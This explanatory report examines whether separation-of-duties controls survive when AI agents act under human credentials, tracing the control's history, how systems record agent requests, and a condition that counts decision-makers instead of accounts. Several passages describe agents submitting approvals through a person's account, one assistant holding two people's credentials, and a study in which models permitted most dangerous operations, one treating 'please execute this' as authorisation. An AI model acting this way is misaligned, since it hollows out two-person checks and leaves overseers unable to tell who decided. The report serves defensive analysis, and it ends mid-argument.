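# Do separation-of-duties controls survive when AI agents act under human identities?

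## What is separation of duties, and what does it assume?

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task among several people so that no one of them can complete it alone. Banks and armed forces relied on it long before they had computers. Organisations now enforce much of it through software, which identifies people by their accounts. An account is an identity that a system records and assigns permissions to. A credential, such as a password, a key or a logged-in session, proves to the system that a request comes from a particular account.

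Suppose a purchasing clerk uses an AI agent (software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal) to clear a backlog of supplier invoices. Working in the clerk's logged-in session, the agent opens an invoice, concludes that it is due and submits a payment request. The payment system records the clerk as the requester. Because the clerk's account can't approve its own request, the system sends it to a supervisor, who approves it. Two accounts took part, as the rule requires. But the clerk may never have looked at the invoice, and the record doesn't show that an agent decided to request the payment. Whether the control still protects the organisation in such a case depends on its purpose and on what its designers assumed about accounts and people.

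### From two keys to the purchasing department

In computing, the idea goes back to an observation that Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, made in 1973. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed it two years later as "separation of privilege", one of eight principles for designing secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different holders, so that no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

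The control still guards against those three hazards. An accident is an honest error, such as a misread invoice, which a second person might catch. A breach of trust is fraud by an insider. Deception covers an outsider tricking one key-holder, and it extends naturally to the theft of one person's credential, since in both cases the attacker gains one key but still lacks the other. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed the key-holders to be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so they need not be human. The argument does assume that whatever defeats one holder will not defeat the other at the same time.

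*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, published in 1987 by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, put people at the centre of separation of duties. Computer security research had until then mostly followed the military's concern with secrecy, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry at least as much about whether their records are true. They proposed two mechanisms. The first was the "well-formed transaction", which lets users change important data only through programs that keep it consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping keeps the two sides of a ledger in balance. The second was separation of duties, in which a different person carries out each part of an operation. A computer can check that its records agree with each other, but it normally has no sensors to check them against the real world, such as the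 stock in a warehouse. Agreement between the people who carry out the operation substitutes for that check.

Clark and Wilson's own example was the purchase of goods, which they divided into four steps:

1. placing the order and entering it in the records;
2. logging the supplier's invoice when it comes in and comparing it with the order;
3. confirming that the delivery has come and is what the invoice describes;
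4. authorising the payment.

A clerk who handled every step of a purchase alone could order from a company that does not exist, enter its invoice, confirm a delivery that never came and send the money, and the records would all match. If someone else confirms deliveries, the fraud works only if that person confirms goods that never arrived. Separating these duties also catches honest mistakes, such as an invoice for a hundred units when the order was for ten, because the person comparing the documents did not write the order.

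In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri suggest that requiring a different user for each of the four steps may be too strict. An organisation might let the person who places an order also record the invoice, as long as the whole task takes at least three users and nobody both orders goods and authorises payment for them.

Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation of duties does not protect against collusion. Two employees who agree to cheat can each perform the step that the other may not, without violating the control. Clark and Wilson advised selecting the people for an operation at random, so that a would-be conspirator cannot know in advance whose help the fraud will need.

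Their paper drew enough interest that 38 researchers, system designers, security managers and consultants met at a workshop in Massachusetts that October to test it. The proceedings were published as Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. One working group discussed random assignment and added other ways to make collusion harder: splitting a task into smaller pieces, rotating staff so that nobody knows how long a colleague will stay in post, and reducing the value that any one worker can reach. The participants also ranked kinds of separation by strength. They put two people doing exactly the same thing, such as two typists keying in the same data, near the weak end. They considered separation stronger when the two use different methods to reach the same result, and stronger still when their motives conflict.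 Clark and Wilson, commenting in the same volume, added that a computer cannot work out whether two people's motives conflict, so a person will usually have to judge whether a given separation is good enough. Much of the control's strength therefore depends on facts about people that are not in a list of accounts.

### Static and dynamic separation

Software can enforce the division in advance or as the work proceeds. Under static separation, an administrator distributes permissions so that nobody holds enough to finish the task alone. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold all the permissions, but the system records who did each step on an order or invoice and prevents anyone from doing two steps on the same one.

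Li and colleagues give the static form an exact condition. Let a task need the permissions $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and let the policy be that at least $k$ users must cooperate to perform it, where $1 < k \le n$. The system is safe if no $k-1$ users together hold all the permissions. In symbols, for every choice of users $u_1,\dots,u_{k-1}$,

$$\mathrm{perms}(u_1)\cup\dots\cup\mathrm{perms}(u_{k-1}) \not\supseteq \{p_1,\dots,p_n\}.$$

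The smallest case has two permissions, to request a payment and to approve it, and $k=2$. Since $k-1$ is 1, the condition is that no single user holds both permissions. It is met if Alice can only request payments and Bob can only approve them. If an administrator also lets Alice approve payments while Bob is on holiday, the condition fails immediately, even if she never uses the new permission, because the condition concerns what a user could do.

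The condition becomes harder to see and to compute as the number of steps grows. In an example that Li and colleagues base on the purchasing case, Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Neither can both order and pay, so a policy requiring two users for that pair of steps is satisfied. But together they hold all four permissions, so a policy requiring three users for the whole task fails, even though each person's permissions look harmless on their own.

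The condition also applies to only one moment at a time, which leaves a loophole. Suppose Bob has permission to place orders and places one. An administrator then replaces that permission with permission to authorise payments, so Bob can authorise payment for his own order. He never held both permissions at once, but the purpose of the policy is still defeated. Li and colleagues suggest clearing unfinished tasks from the system before withdrawing a permission, or adding a dynamic check by keeping a history of who did what.

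Access-control standards also use the word "dynamic" for a weaker control. Many systems grant permissions through roles, such as "purchasing officer", and can stop a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. This does not separate duties, because the user can end the session, start another in the second role and finish the task alone.

A proper dynamic check compares the people involved in one item of work. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a voucher for a cheque. A clerk must prepare the voucher, a supervisor must approve it, and a clerk must issue the cheque. Tom, a clerk, prepares the voucher, and the system records his name against that step. Dick, a supervisor, approves it. If Tom then tries to issue the cheque, the system finds his name in the voucher's history and refuses. He may still issue cheques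 for vouchers he hasn't handled, because that is part of a clerk's job. Harry, another clerk, can issue this one. The constraint is attached to the voucher, much as signatures stay on a paper form.

The case for the dynamic version is mostly practical. In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, Nash and Poland describe an office in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. A strict static rule would forbid an idle officer to help with a backlog of data entry. Real offices allow that, but they do not let the officer verify an invoice he entered himself. Even the dynamic rule can stop work, for instance at lunchtime, when the only person present who may perform the next step has already performed an earlier one. If the rules leave no way round this, staff will break them, and Nash and Poland give the example of "borrowing" passwords.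 They propose letting a second authorised person redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, as one might cross out a signature and have someone else sign.

The borrowed password is an old version of the problem in the payment case. When a colleague logs in with it, the system still compares account names, but the names no longer show who is at the keyboard. Neither form of separation compares people directly, because static separation compares the permissions attached to accounts and dynamic separation compares the accounts recorded in a history of actions.

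### Three controls in everyday use

The two-person rule, which requires two different people for an action, is the simplest case of separation of duties. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device of the time, the Racal-Guardata RGL250, that applied the rule to payment instructions between banks. The device produced an authentication code, in effect a signature, only after one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team had approved the instruction. Several thousand units were in use, and auditors accepted them. The clerk who typed in the payment details never logged on, which seems odd to a security researcher, but the institutions did not mind because the officers answered for the accuracy of what they approved. A two-person rule can therefore be sound without identifying who prepared the request, provided that two identified people really do check it. This is directly relevant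 to requests that agents prepare, because the control then depends heavily on how well those two people check them.

Change approval applies the same idea to software. Someone other than the person who wrote a change must accept it before it reaches production, the live system the organisation depends on. This control descends from what Clark and Wilson called the most basic rule of separation. Under that rule, a person who can create a program for handling the records must not be allowed to run it, so bringing a new program into use takes two people.

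An access review is a periodic check of whether each account should keep its permissions. Katzke and Ruthberg record a version from the identity group at the 1987 workshop, which was to find every enrolled user and ask whether each was still alive, still an employee and still authorised to use the system.

### Four assumptions about accounts and people

All of these controls assume that one account stands for one person. Clark and Wilson gave the reason in their comments in Katzke and Ruthberg: "It is people who commit fraud, not processes or principals." A principal is the entity to which a system grants permissions, roughly an account. They asked how a computer could tell whether two principals belong to the same person. The only answer they found was more separation of duties, with two people required to register each new user and every registration tied to a unique identification of the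 person. The workshop's identity group drew up matching rules, under which each identifier belongs to one human being, groups may not share one, and nobody may have two within the same organisation. An employee with two accounts could request a payment from one and approve it from the other. In terms of the condition above, $k$ accounts would have cooperated, but fewer than $k$ people.

Separation of duties requires one account per person. Computer systems don't inherently enforce this, so somebody has to maintain it. Saltzer and Schroeder saw good reasons to give one user two principals, one of them without access to valuable data, to limit accidents. They also imagined a principal that only a whole committee could use.

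The controls also assume that the account holder chooses what the account does. The decision-maker is the person or agent that selects an action, whichever account it is done under. In the older literature, the decision-maker and the account holder are nearly always the same. Saltzer and Schroeder treat the user as the individual who takes on accountability for what an executing program does. This is reasonable when the program does what its user directs, but less so when the program decides for itself which invoices to pay.

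Sandhu did consider programs that make decisions. Software might, for example, approve the voucher after verifying that the supplier has delivered. Some had argued that a single program could then carry out all three steps, as long as its programmer did not also operate it. Sandhu disagreed. He wanted three separate programs, with no one programmer able to modify all three, so that the duties were separated among the people who wrote the steps instead of the people who performed them. This is a sensible answer for conventional software, where somebody sets the approval rule beforehand and others can read it. It suits an agent poorly, because an agent chooses its actions as it goes, based on its instructions and whatever it reads. There may be no programmer who wrote the decision to pay a particular invoice, and therefore no one to keep separate from the programmers of the other steps.

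The 1987 workshop also discussed how one party should act for another. According to Katzke and Ruthberg, its identity group thought that the delegate should receive access explicitly and should not operate under the delegator's identity. The clerk in the payment case did operate under the delegator's identity.

Separation of duties also assumes that the people judge independently. The workshop group that studied how records correspond to reality required every verification to involve two or more people "working independently". Needham's argument fails without a similar requirement, because the second key adds little if one deception can reach both key-holders. Yet the formal condition only counts users. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2005) noted in *Beyond Separation of Duty* that a number also cannot specify who the users should be. A hospital may need one of them to be a physician, and a company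 may need an accountant. Their algebra lets a policy require, for example, either a manager or two different clerks, but it still gives no way to state that the second clerk looked at the evidence and would have refused had it been wrong.

The last assumption is that the record correctly identifies who acted. A dynamic check depends on this during the task, since it can stop Tom from issuing the cheque for a voucher he prepared only if the record shows that he prepared it. Auditors depend on it afterwards. Sandhu called for systems to record user identities "with guaranteed correctness" and complained that commercial products of the day, including IBM's RACF, could not do so. In a follow-up paper presented at a January 1989 workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, Clark and Wilson wanted systems to bind each piece of data to its author and to authenticate users without shared identities.

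Even in this literature, the name in the record did not always identify the person who did the work. Sandhu went further than Nash and Poland's remedy for the lunchtime jam. If a supervisor has prepared a voucher and nobody else is free to approve it, a clerk may take over the attribution for the preparation without redoing it, and the supervisor may then approve the voucher. The clerk's name then shows who accepts responsibility for the preparation. As safeguards, the clerk agrees to the substitution and an audit trail can keep the original entry. When an agent files a payment request under the clerk's account, the substitution happens without anyone deciding to make it, and there may be no original entry to keep.

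## What does a system see when an agent uses a person's credential?

When a request reaches the payment system, the system checks the credential that came with it, looks up what the account may do and logs the request. It cannot directly observe whether the clerk or an agent made the request. Agents commonly get the clerk's authority by inheriting a login from the terminal they run in, driving a browser that is already signed in, using a stored key, or receiving an access token after the clerk agrees to a consent screen. These routes differ in what the service can detect, and in whether anyone can withdraw the agent's access without also locking out the clerk.

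### A login inherited from the terminal

Programmers type commands into a terminal, usually on a machine where they have already logged in to the systems they work on. A coding agent on the same machine can issue the same commands with the same logins. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, allows for this. Its *Authorization* section (2025) makes authorisation optional and has locally run tools "retrieve credentials from the environment", meaning they use credentials the user has already set up on the machine.

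In the blog post *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains that developers choose which credentials an agent uses and often pick their own administrator credentials. AWS can check that the credentials are valid and permit the action, but its access rules cannot distinguish the developer from the agent unless something adds a marker to the request.

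AWS itself adds a marker when the agent works through a tool server that AWS runs. A sample log record in the post shows someone reading a stored file under a role called DeveloperRole, with the tool server's name in an extra field, invokedBy. An administrator can use the marker to block deletions that come through the tool server while still letting the developer delete files by hand. But coding agents can usually run ordinary commands too. If the agent deletes a file that way, the request goes straight to AWS without the marker, and the rule doesn't block it. The marker is therefore good evidence that a request came through a tool server, but a request without it could have come from either a person or an agent.

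To withdraw the agent's access, someone must stop the agent or end the login, and ending the login also ends the developer's access. Limits on permissions affect the developer too. AWS notes that a cap on the developer's existing role restricts everything the developer does with that role.

### A signed-in browser

When a person signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. When an agent clicks buttons and fills in forms in that browser, the browser sends the same cookie. The site can check that the session is still valid. Its log typically records the account, time, network address and browser type, which can all be the same as when the person is clicking.

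In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, South (2025) considers it nearly impossible to tell the actions of an agent working in a user's session from the user's own. The agent also avoids any controls that the organisation has placed on its APIs, the interfaces through which programs normally call a service. South describes a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, that would let agents sign their web requests cryptographically. Sites could then identify agents whose operators choose to sign, but could not conclude that an unsigned request came from a person. Signing out cuts off the agent but also ends the user's session.

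### A stored key

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests. The user creates one in a service's settings and pastes it into the agent's configuration. The service looks up the account the key belongs to and applies that account's permissions.

The log may also show which key came with the request. If the user created and labelled a key for the agent alone, an auditor can pick out the agent's requests, which is usually not possible with the terminal or the browser. But this depends on the user's habits, and anyone who copies the key can use it. Deleting the key removes the agent's access without affecting the user's own login, though this works less well if several agents share the key. Microsoft warned in July 2026 security guidance that shared secrets erase accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete.

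### An OAuth token

OAuth is a standard for giving an application limited access to a user's account, such as permission to read a calendar, without giving it the password. The agent's software sends the user's browser to an authorisation server, often the organisation's own login system. The user signs in there and sees a list of the permissions, called scopes, that the software would receive. If the user agrees, the server returns a temporary code, which the software exchanges for an access token. The software then sends the token with each request.

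*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, includes an example of a token that identifies only the user. The token has five fields, shown here with values for the payment case.

| Field | Meaning | Value in the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| iss | the server that issued the token | the company's login system |
| sub | the user the token is about | the clerk |
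| aud | the service that should accept it | the payment system |
| scope | what the holder may do | submit payment requests |
| exp | when it expires | one hour from now |

The payment system can check every one of these fields, and none of them refers to the agent. A token may also carry a client ID, which identifies the software that requested it, so the log can show which application a request came through. This is useful, but it doesn't identify the decision-maker, because ordinary OAuth applications have client IDs too, including those in which a person initiates every action. The ID can also be weak identification. South points out that MCP has relied on a scheme in which any program can register itself and receive an ID, with no link to an accountable developer or organisation.

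Withdrawing the agent's access is simpler than with a terminal or a browser, because the user or an administrator can cancel the agent's grant without affecting the user's own login. The cancellation may not take effect at once, because a service that checks only the token's contents will accept it until it expires. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage from leaks, and these also reduce the delay. Under RFC 8693, cancelling a token does not necessarily cancel another token that a program has already obtained in exchange for it.

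### Impersonation in RFC 8693

RFC 8693 defines impersonation for cases where one program must call another on a user's behalf. Suppose program A calls service C for user B. If A impersonates B, A receives B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context", so the call appears to C to come from B.

Jones and colleagues allow an impersonation token to be limited in scope or time, or to work only once, so a token can tightly restrict an agent and still hide it completely. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the token can identify both the agent and the person.

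Whether the result is delegation or impersonation depends partly on what A sends to the authorisation server. A must submit a token that represents the user, and it may add one that represents itself. Delegation is impossible without the second token. The authorisation server may still be able to identify A as the requester, since the standard permits but doesn't require other parts of the identity system to detect an impersonation. C receives no information about the impersonation in either case.

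An agent can use an inherited login, a signed-in browser or a stored key without exchanging any tokens. The effect on the receiving service is usually the same, so the term "impersonation" applies in these cases too.

### One request from instruction to payment

Suppose the clerk asks their agent to pay whatever invoices are due, and the agent connects to the payment system through an MCP tool server, using OAuth.

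1. The clerk types the instruction into the agent's application. If the application keeps a history, the instruction is in it, but it mentions no particular invoice.
2. The agent reads the invoices, concludes that one for £4,800 is due and prepares a call to the payment tool. This is the moment of decision, and only the agent's application is in a position to record it.
3. The application sends the call to the tool server with a token issued for that server. The server confirms that the token is meant for it. Its log can include the clerk's name, the application's client ID and the details of the call.
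4. The tool server now needs a token for the payment system. Under the rules of the Model Context Protocol it must not pass on the token it received, so it obtains a separate one. If the new token follows the impersonation pattern, its subject is the clerk, and **the agent disappears from the record here**. Even a client ID would now identify the tool server, because that is the software that requested the token.
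5. The payment system checks the token and the clerk's permissions, records the clerk as the requester and sends the request to the supervisor.

The rule in step 4 exists to stop a token meant for one service from working at another. The tool server therefore needs another way to identify itself to the system behind it. According to South, MCP has not fully standardised this, and developers often write their own solutions. That code can determine whether any trace of the agent reaches the payment system. On the other routes, the trace is usually lost sooner, when a plain command leaves the developer's machine or when the browser submits the form.

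An investigator may be able to reconstruct the agent's part afterwards. Microsoft says the logs would need to record, among other things, the agent's identity, the role it used, the user it acted for, and correlation IDs, which are shared reference numbers that link the agent's application to the tool call and the final system. Without these records, Microsoft argues, teams cannot reliably reconstruct what was intended. But a dynamic separation check uses only the payment system's own history, so investigators can use the tool server's log to explain a bad payment later, but the check cannot use it to stop the payment.

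### Why organisations build it this way

Borrowing the user's credential is convenient because nobody has to create an account for the agent, decide what it may do or remember to close the account later. In another post, *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*, AWS reports that customers wanted agents to work with their existing permissions, without having to build a separate permissions model for AI.

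The arrangement also limits the agent to what the user is permitted to do. According to the AWS troubleshooting guide, its tool server "uses your credentials", so a call fails if the user lacks permission to make it directly. The agent in the payment case can't approve its own request, because the clerk's account can't. The agent adds nothing to any user's permissions, so it doesn't break the static condition that Li and colleagues set out. If no group of $k-1$ users could finish the task before the agent arrived, no such group can finish it now.

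Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is an advantage, because an organisation that gave its agents separate accounts with careless permissions could end up worse off. But organisations have often given users broad permissions because they also relied on the users' judgement. AWS makes this argument about developers, who have broad rights to delete data because they can recognise what matters. An agent with the same rights might mistake production data for temporary files, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds. OAuth scopes can restrict the agent further, but an agent that inherits a login or uses a signed-in browser can normally do everything the session allows.

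### How common is it?

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, run in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, 31% of respondents said that agents operate under a human user's identity. 52% said that agents use an identity belonging to an application or workload, 43% a shared service account, and 36% a dedicated identity. The answers overlap because many organisations do several of these things. In a separate question, 23% said that an agent's access depends on the permissions of the person making the request.

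A survey of 202 IT and security leaders produced much lower figures. Enterprise Management Associates conducted it for Cequence, which sells API security, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports the results. Nearly 11% gave agents the full permissions of whoever deployed them, and only 3% acknowledged that agents share credentials with human or service accounts or inherit credentials from them. The true rate of borrowing may well be higher than 3%, because another 32.2% said that they require unique agent identities but don't enforce the rule consistently.

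Both sponsors sell products for the problem they asked about, and neither survey appears to have used a random sample. Together, the surveys suggest that agents commonly act under human identities, though this is not the usual arrangement.

There is less evidence on the individual routes. An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey of 285 respondents, paid for by the identity company Strata, found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Some of those credentials presumably belong to service accounts. Agents' credentials may also stay in use for a long time. In Baron's survey, 33% of respondents didn't know how often their organisation replaces them, and 9% said it rarely or never does.

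Baron also asked whether organisations can distinguish agents' actions from people's, and 68% could not do so "very clearly". The survey's press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omits "very", but the 68% may include organisations that can distinguish the two fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they can trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it. SecureWorld's figures also suggest a mixed picture, as 46% of organisations could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days.

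### Which assumptions fail

One of the four assumptions behind separation of duties, that each account is tied to one person, still holds when an agent borrows a credential. The clerk's account still belongs only to the clerk, who hasn't gained a second one. If the payment system finds two account names in an invoice's history, they still belong to two different people.

The assumption that the account holder chooses what the account does is false whenever the agent selects the action. It holds if the clerk has read the invoice and told the agent to pay exactly that one, because the agent then does little more than enter the payment. The payment system receives the same request in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

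The assumption that the record identifies who acted also fails. An entry with the clerk's name correctly shows whose authority the request used, but it doesn't show whether the clerk or an agent acted unless the request carried a marker identifying the agent or another log records who acted.

The supervisor's judgement remains independent when an agent holds only the clerk's login, at least as far as the credential is concerned. The agent has no access to the supervisor's account, and the supervisor can still open the invoice, compare it with the order and refuse to pay.

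## Does a two-person rule still involve two decision-makers?

If an agent has only the clerk's login, the supervisor's approval is still a second decision. It may not be one if the agent can also use the supervisor's login, or if another agent approves on the supervisor's behalf. The payment system records two account names in every case. To tell the cases apart, an organisation has to count the parties that can choose an action, which the usual condition for separation of duties doesn't require.

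### Counting decision-makers instead of accounts

Li and colleagues call a system safe when no $k-1$ users together hold all $n$ permissions that a task needs. They define a "user" as whatever the system assigns permissions to, which in practice means an account. The version below is this report's own adaptation for agents, and it counts decision-makers instead.

Let $D$ be the set of all decision-makers, both people and agents. For each decision-maker $d$, let $A(d)$ be the accounts through which $d$ can get something done without any other decision-maker having to agree. The permissions that $d$ can reach are then

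$$\mathrm{reach}(d)=\bigcup_{a\in A(d)}\mathrm{perms}(a),$$

and the system is safe if, for every choice of $d_1,\dots,d_{k-1}$ from $D$,

$$\mathrm{reach}(d_1)\cup\dots\cup\mathrm{reach}(d_{k-1})\not\supseteq\{p_1,\dots,p_n\}.$$

$A(d)$ includes $d$'s own account, any account whose credential $d$ holds, and any account operated by an agent that follows $d$'s instructions. It doesn't include a colleague's account, even if $d$ manages that colleague, because the colleague can refuse. An agent might refuse too, so whether its account belongs in $A(d)$ depends on how it responds to $d$'s instructions. If $d$ set the agent up to carry out instructions, the safer assumption is that the agent will comply.

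This condition is at least as strict as the original because everyone can reach the permissions of their own account, so any $k-1$ users who break the original condition also break this one. The reverse isn't true, as the examples below show. The two conditions agree when each decision-maker can act only through their own account, which is roughly what Clark and Wilson wanted their registration rules to guarantee.

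Checking the stricter condition requires more information than checking the original. Li and colleagues proved that checking the original is coNP-complete in general, which means, roughly, that no known method is fast on every large case. It is easy when $k=2$, because an administrator only has to confirm that no single user holds every permission. The decision-maker version is just as easy for $k=2$ once $A(d)$ is known, but a table of permissions doesn't contain $A(d)$. Somebody has to find out which agents hold which credentials and whose instructions they follow.

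### The purchasing example

This example uses two steps from Clark and Wilson's purchase, ordering the goods and authorising payment. Alice's account can order, Bob's can authorise payment, and the policy requires two parties. The table applies both conditions to five arrangements. In the last one, an administrator has moved Alice's ordering permission to an account for the agent and given her account permission to authorise payment instead.

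| Arrangement | Account test | Who can reach both permissions? | Decision-maker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent orders through her account, and Bob approves the payment himself | Pass | Nobody | Pass |
| One agent holds both Alice's and Bob's credentials | Pass | The agent | Fail |
| Alice and Bob each have an agent, and Bob's approves every request | Pass | Alice and her agent | Fail |
| Alice and Bob each have an agent, and Bob's examines each request and can refuse it | Pass | Nobody | Pass, but no person decides |
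| The agent orders through its own account, and Alice approves the payment | Pass | Alice | Fail |

The account test gives the same answer every time, because no account ever holds both permissions.

The rule still works when Bob approves the payment himself. Alice and her agent are two decision-makers, but they can only place orders. The arrangement relies heavily on Bob, who may be the only person to look at the purchase. By contrast, the bank device that Nash and Poland described required two approvers.

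An agent could end up with both people's credentials innocently. Suppose a purchasing department shares one assistant, and Alice and Bob each sign in so it can help with their own work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that serve several people while the organisation's records don't show whom each task was for. If the assistant misreads a quotation, it can order the wrong goods as Alice and then authorise payment for them as Bob.

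*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approval steps for agents, compares this kind of weakness to phishing. A password and a one-time code are normally two separate protections, but they amount to one if the victim types both into the same fake page. By the paper's criterion, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who compromises the agent cannot produce the approval. Bob's approval fails this test because an attacker who compromises the shared assistant can produce it.

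### When Bob's agent does the approving

"Approves automatically" can mean several things. If Bob's agent approves every request, then Alice's agent has effectively authorised the payment by placing the order. Bob might instead tell his agent to approve anything under £500. He has made one decision about a whole class of payments, and the organisation no longer has a two-party rule for purchases below that amount, which it may accept as long as it knows.

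If Bob's agent compares the invoice with the order and sometimes refuses, there are two decision-makers and the condition holds. They could still make the same mistake, especially if both agents run on the same model. Two agents can also satisfy the two-person rule without any person being involved, and the payment system's record looks the same as it did when two people decided.

At one fintech startup, agents submitted the second approval on code changes. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines those changes using the platform's records and transcripts of the agents' sessions. Its author owns the "lead account", which approved many of the changes. While the startup had an approval gate, that account approved 86 pull requests (proposed code changes) that did not come from bots, and an agent session submitted every one of those approvals.

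The startup intended the process to work this way. The agent reviewed an engineer's change, checked that the approval would apply to the latest version and that the automated tests had passed, and submitted the approval through the lead's account. GitHub, the platform hosting the code, recorded an approval from an account other than the author's, as the rule required. Some approvals may have carried out a decision the lead had already made, while others may have rested entirely on the agent's assessment, but GitHub's record would be the same in either case. None of the sources the study examined, including the transcripts, recorded the decision to accept a change, so the study could not establish which approvals were the lead's own decisions.

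### When a separate account creates a false second party

In the last row of the table, the agent has its own account, so the record correctly shows that the agent placed the order and Alice authorised the payment. But Alice can tell the agent to order from a company she controls and then approve the payment. This is the fraud that Clark and Wilson's division of the purchase was meant to prevent.

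The account test would have caught this if the agent had used Alice's credential. Her account would have needed permission both to order and to authorise payment, so the static condition would have failed. A dynamic check would have found her name against both steps. When the agent has a separate account, the test misses the problem because the record shows a second name, even though nobody has been added who can stop Alice.

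Alice's approval can still be useful. If the agent chooses the supplier itself and gets the quantity wrong, Alice may well notice, and she is then a second decision-maker. In Needham's terms, the arrangement still gives some protection against accidents and against an outsider who deceives the agent, but none against a breach of trust by Alice.

Designers can easily build the account test into new systems. *ContextNest* (2026) describes software for governing the documents that AI agents rely on. In its governed mode, one principal must write a version and a different one must publish it, which the paper presents as standard separation of duties. If an agent has its own principal, its sponsor could dictate a draft to it and then publish the draft without breaking that rule. *PCM* (2026) describes a protocol for messages between agents that has a stricter rule for its broadest grants of authority.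 If the person the requesting agent acts for approves such a grant, the protocol counts that as self-approval.

### Why dynamic separation fails in the same cases

Dynamic separation checks who did what on a particular purchase using a record of which accounts acted, so it may be less suited to agents than it seems.

Wang and Li, in *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies*, give a precise account of such a check. For each task in progress, the system keeps a set $U_{past}$ of the users who have performed at least one step. It lets a user $u$ perform the next step only if some set of users that includes everyone in $U_{past}\cup\{u\}$ could satisfy the policy by the time the task is finished. In their notation, a policy requiring at least two users is

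$$\mathrm{All}\otimes\mathrm{All}^{+}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that the set of users must divide into two parts with nobody in common. One part must contain exactly one user, and the other at least one.

Suppose the shared assistant places an order with Alice's credential, so that $U_{past}=\{\text{Alice}\}$, and then submits the payment approval with Bob's. The system checks the set $\{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}\}$ and allows the payment because the set can be divided into two non-empty parts, as required. If the system tracked decision-makers instead, the set would contain only the assistant and couldn't be divided this way, so the system would refuse the payment.

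If Bob's agent approves everything, the purchase history again lists Alice and Bob, although only Alice's agent made a choice about this purchase. If Alice's agent has its own account, the history lists the agent and Alice. The two-person check then passes whether the agent chose the supplier or Alice dictated the order, because her instruction is recorded in the agent's application and not in the purchase history.

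More reliable authentication wouldn't fix this. Sandhu wanted systems to record user identities with guaranteed correctness, and in all of these cases they do, in that every credential is genuine and every account name is right. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) makes the more general point that each conventional control is correct for the kind of principal it was designed for.

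### Is an agent just another tool?

There is a good argument that agents acting under human identities are nothing new. Scripts and spreadsheet macros have run under user accounts for decades. If Alice writes a macro that places fifty orders, nobody thinks a third party has joined the process. The macro has her permissions, she chose to run it, and she answers for the result. On this view, an agent is a more capable macro, and the two people in the two-person rule are still Alice and Bob, whatever software they use.

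*AI Agents Security*, a blog post recommending that agents act on behalf of their users, argues that an agent can do no damage its user couldn't do alone if it can reach only what the user can reach. Amazon made a related argument about a December 2025 AWS outage that, the Financial Times reported, followed changes made by Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company blamed "user error, not AI error" and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

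The comparison with macros works when Alice's agent has only her credential, because the agent changes how orders get placed but payment still needs Bob. It doesn't work when one agent has both credentials, because a macro that stored Alice's and Bob's passwords, and used one to order and the other to pay, would also defeat the two-person rule. The claim about damage has the same limit, since it compares an agent with one user. An agent with both credentials can order goods and pay for them, which neither Alice nor Bob can do alone.

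The comparison is also weaker when the software decides whether to approve. Bob can read a script's approval rule before installing it, so installing it can reasonably count as deciding on each payment, but he can't rely on an agent's instructions in the same way.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a similar situation by instructing three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous computer operation. Each model judged 150 cases five times, at the setting meant to make its output least random. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Across the three models, 78.1% of decisions on dangerous operations were to permit them. One model treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation.

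These cases involved computer commands, not payments, and better instructions might produce better decisions. Human reviewers are also inconsistent, but that is a reason to ask Bob about each payment rather than rely on his one-time approval of an agent's instructions.

That leaves the claim that the user remains responsible, which I think is the strongest part of the argument.

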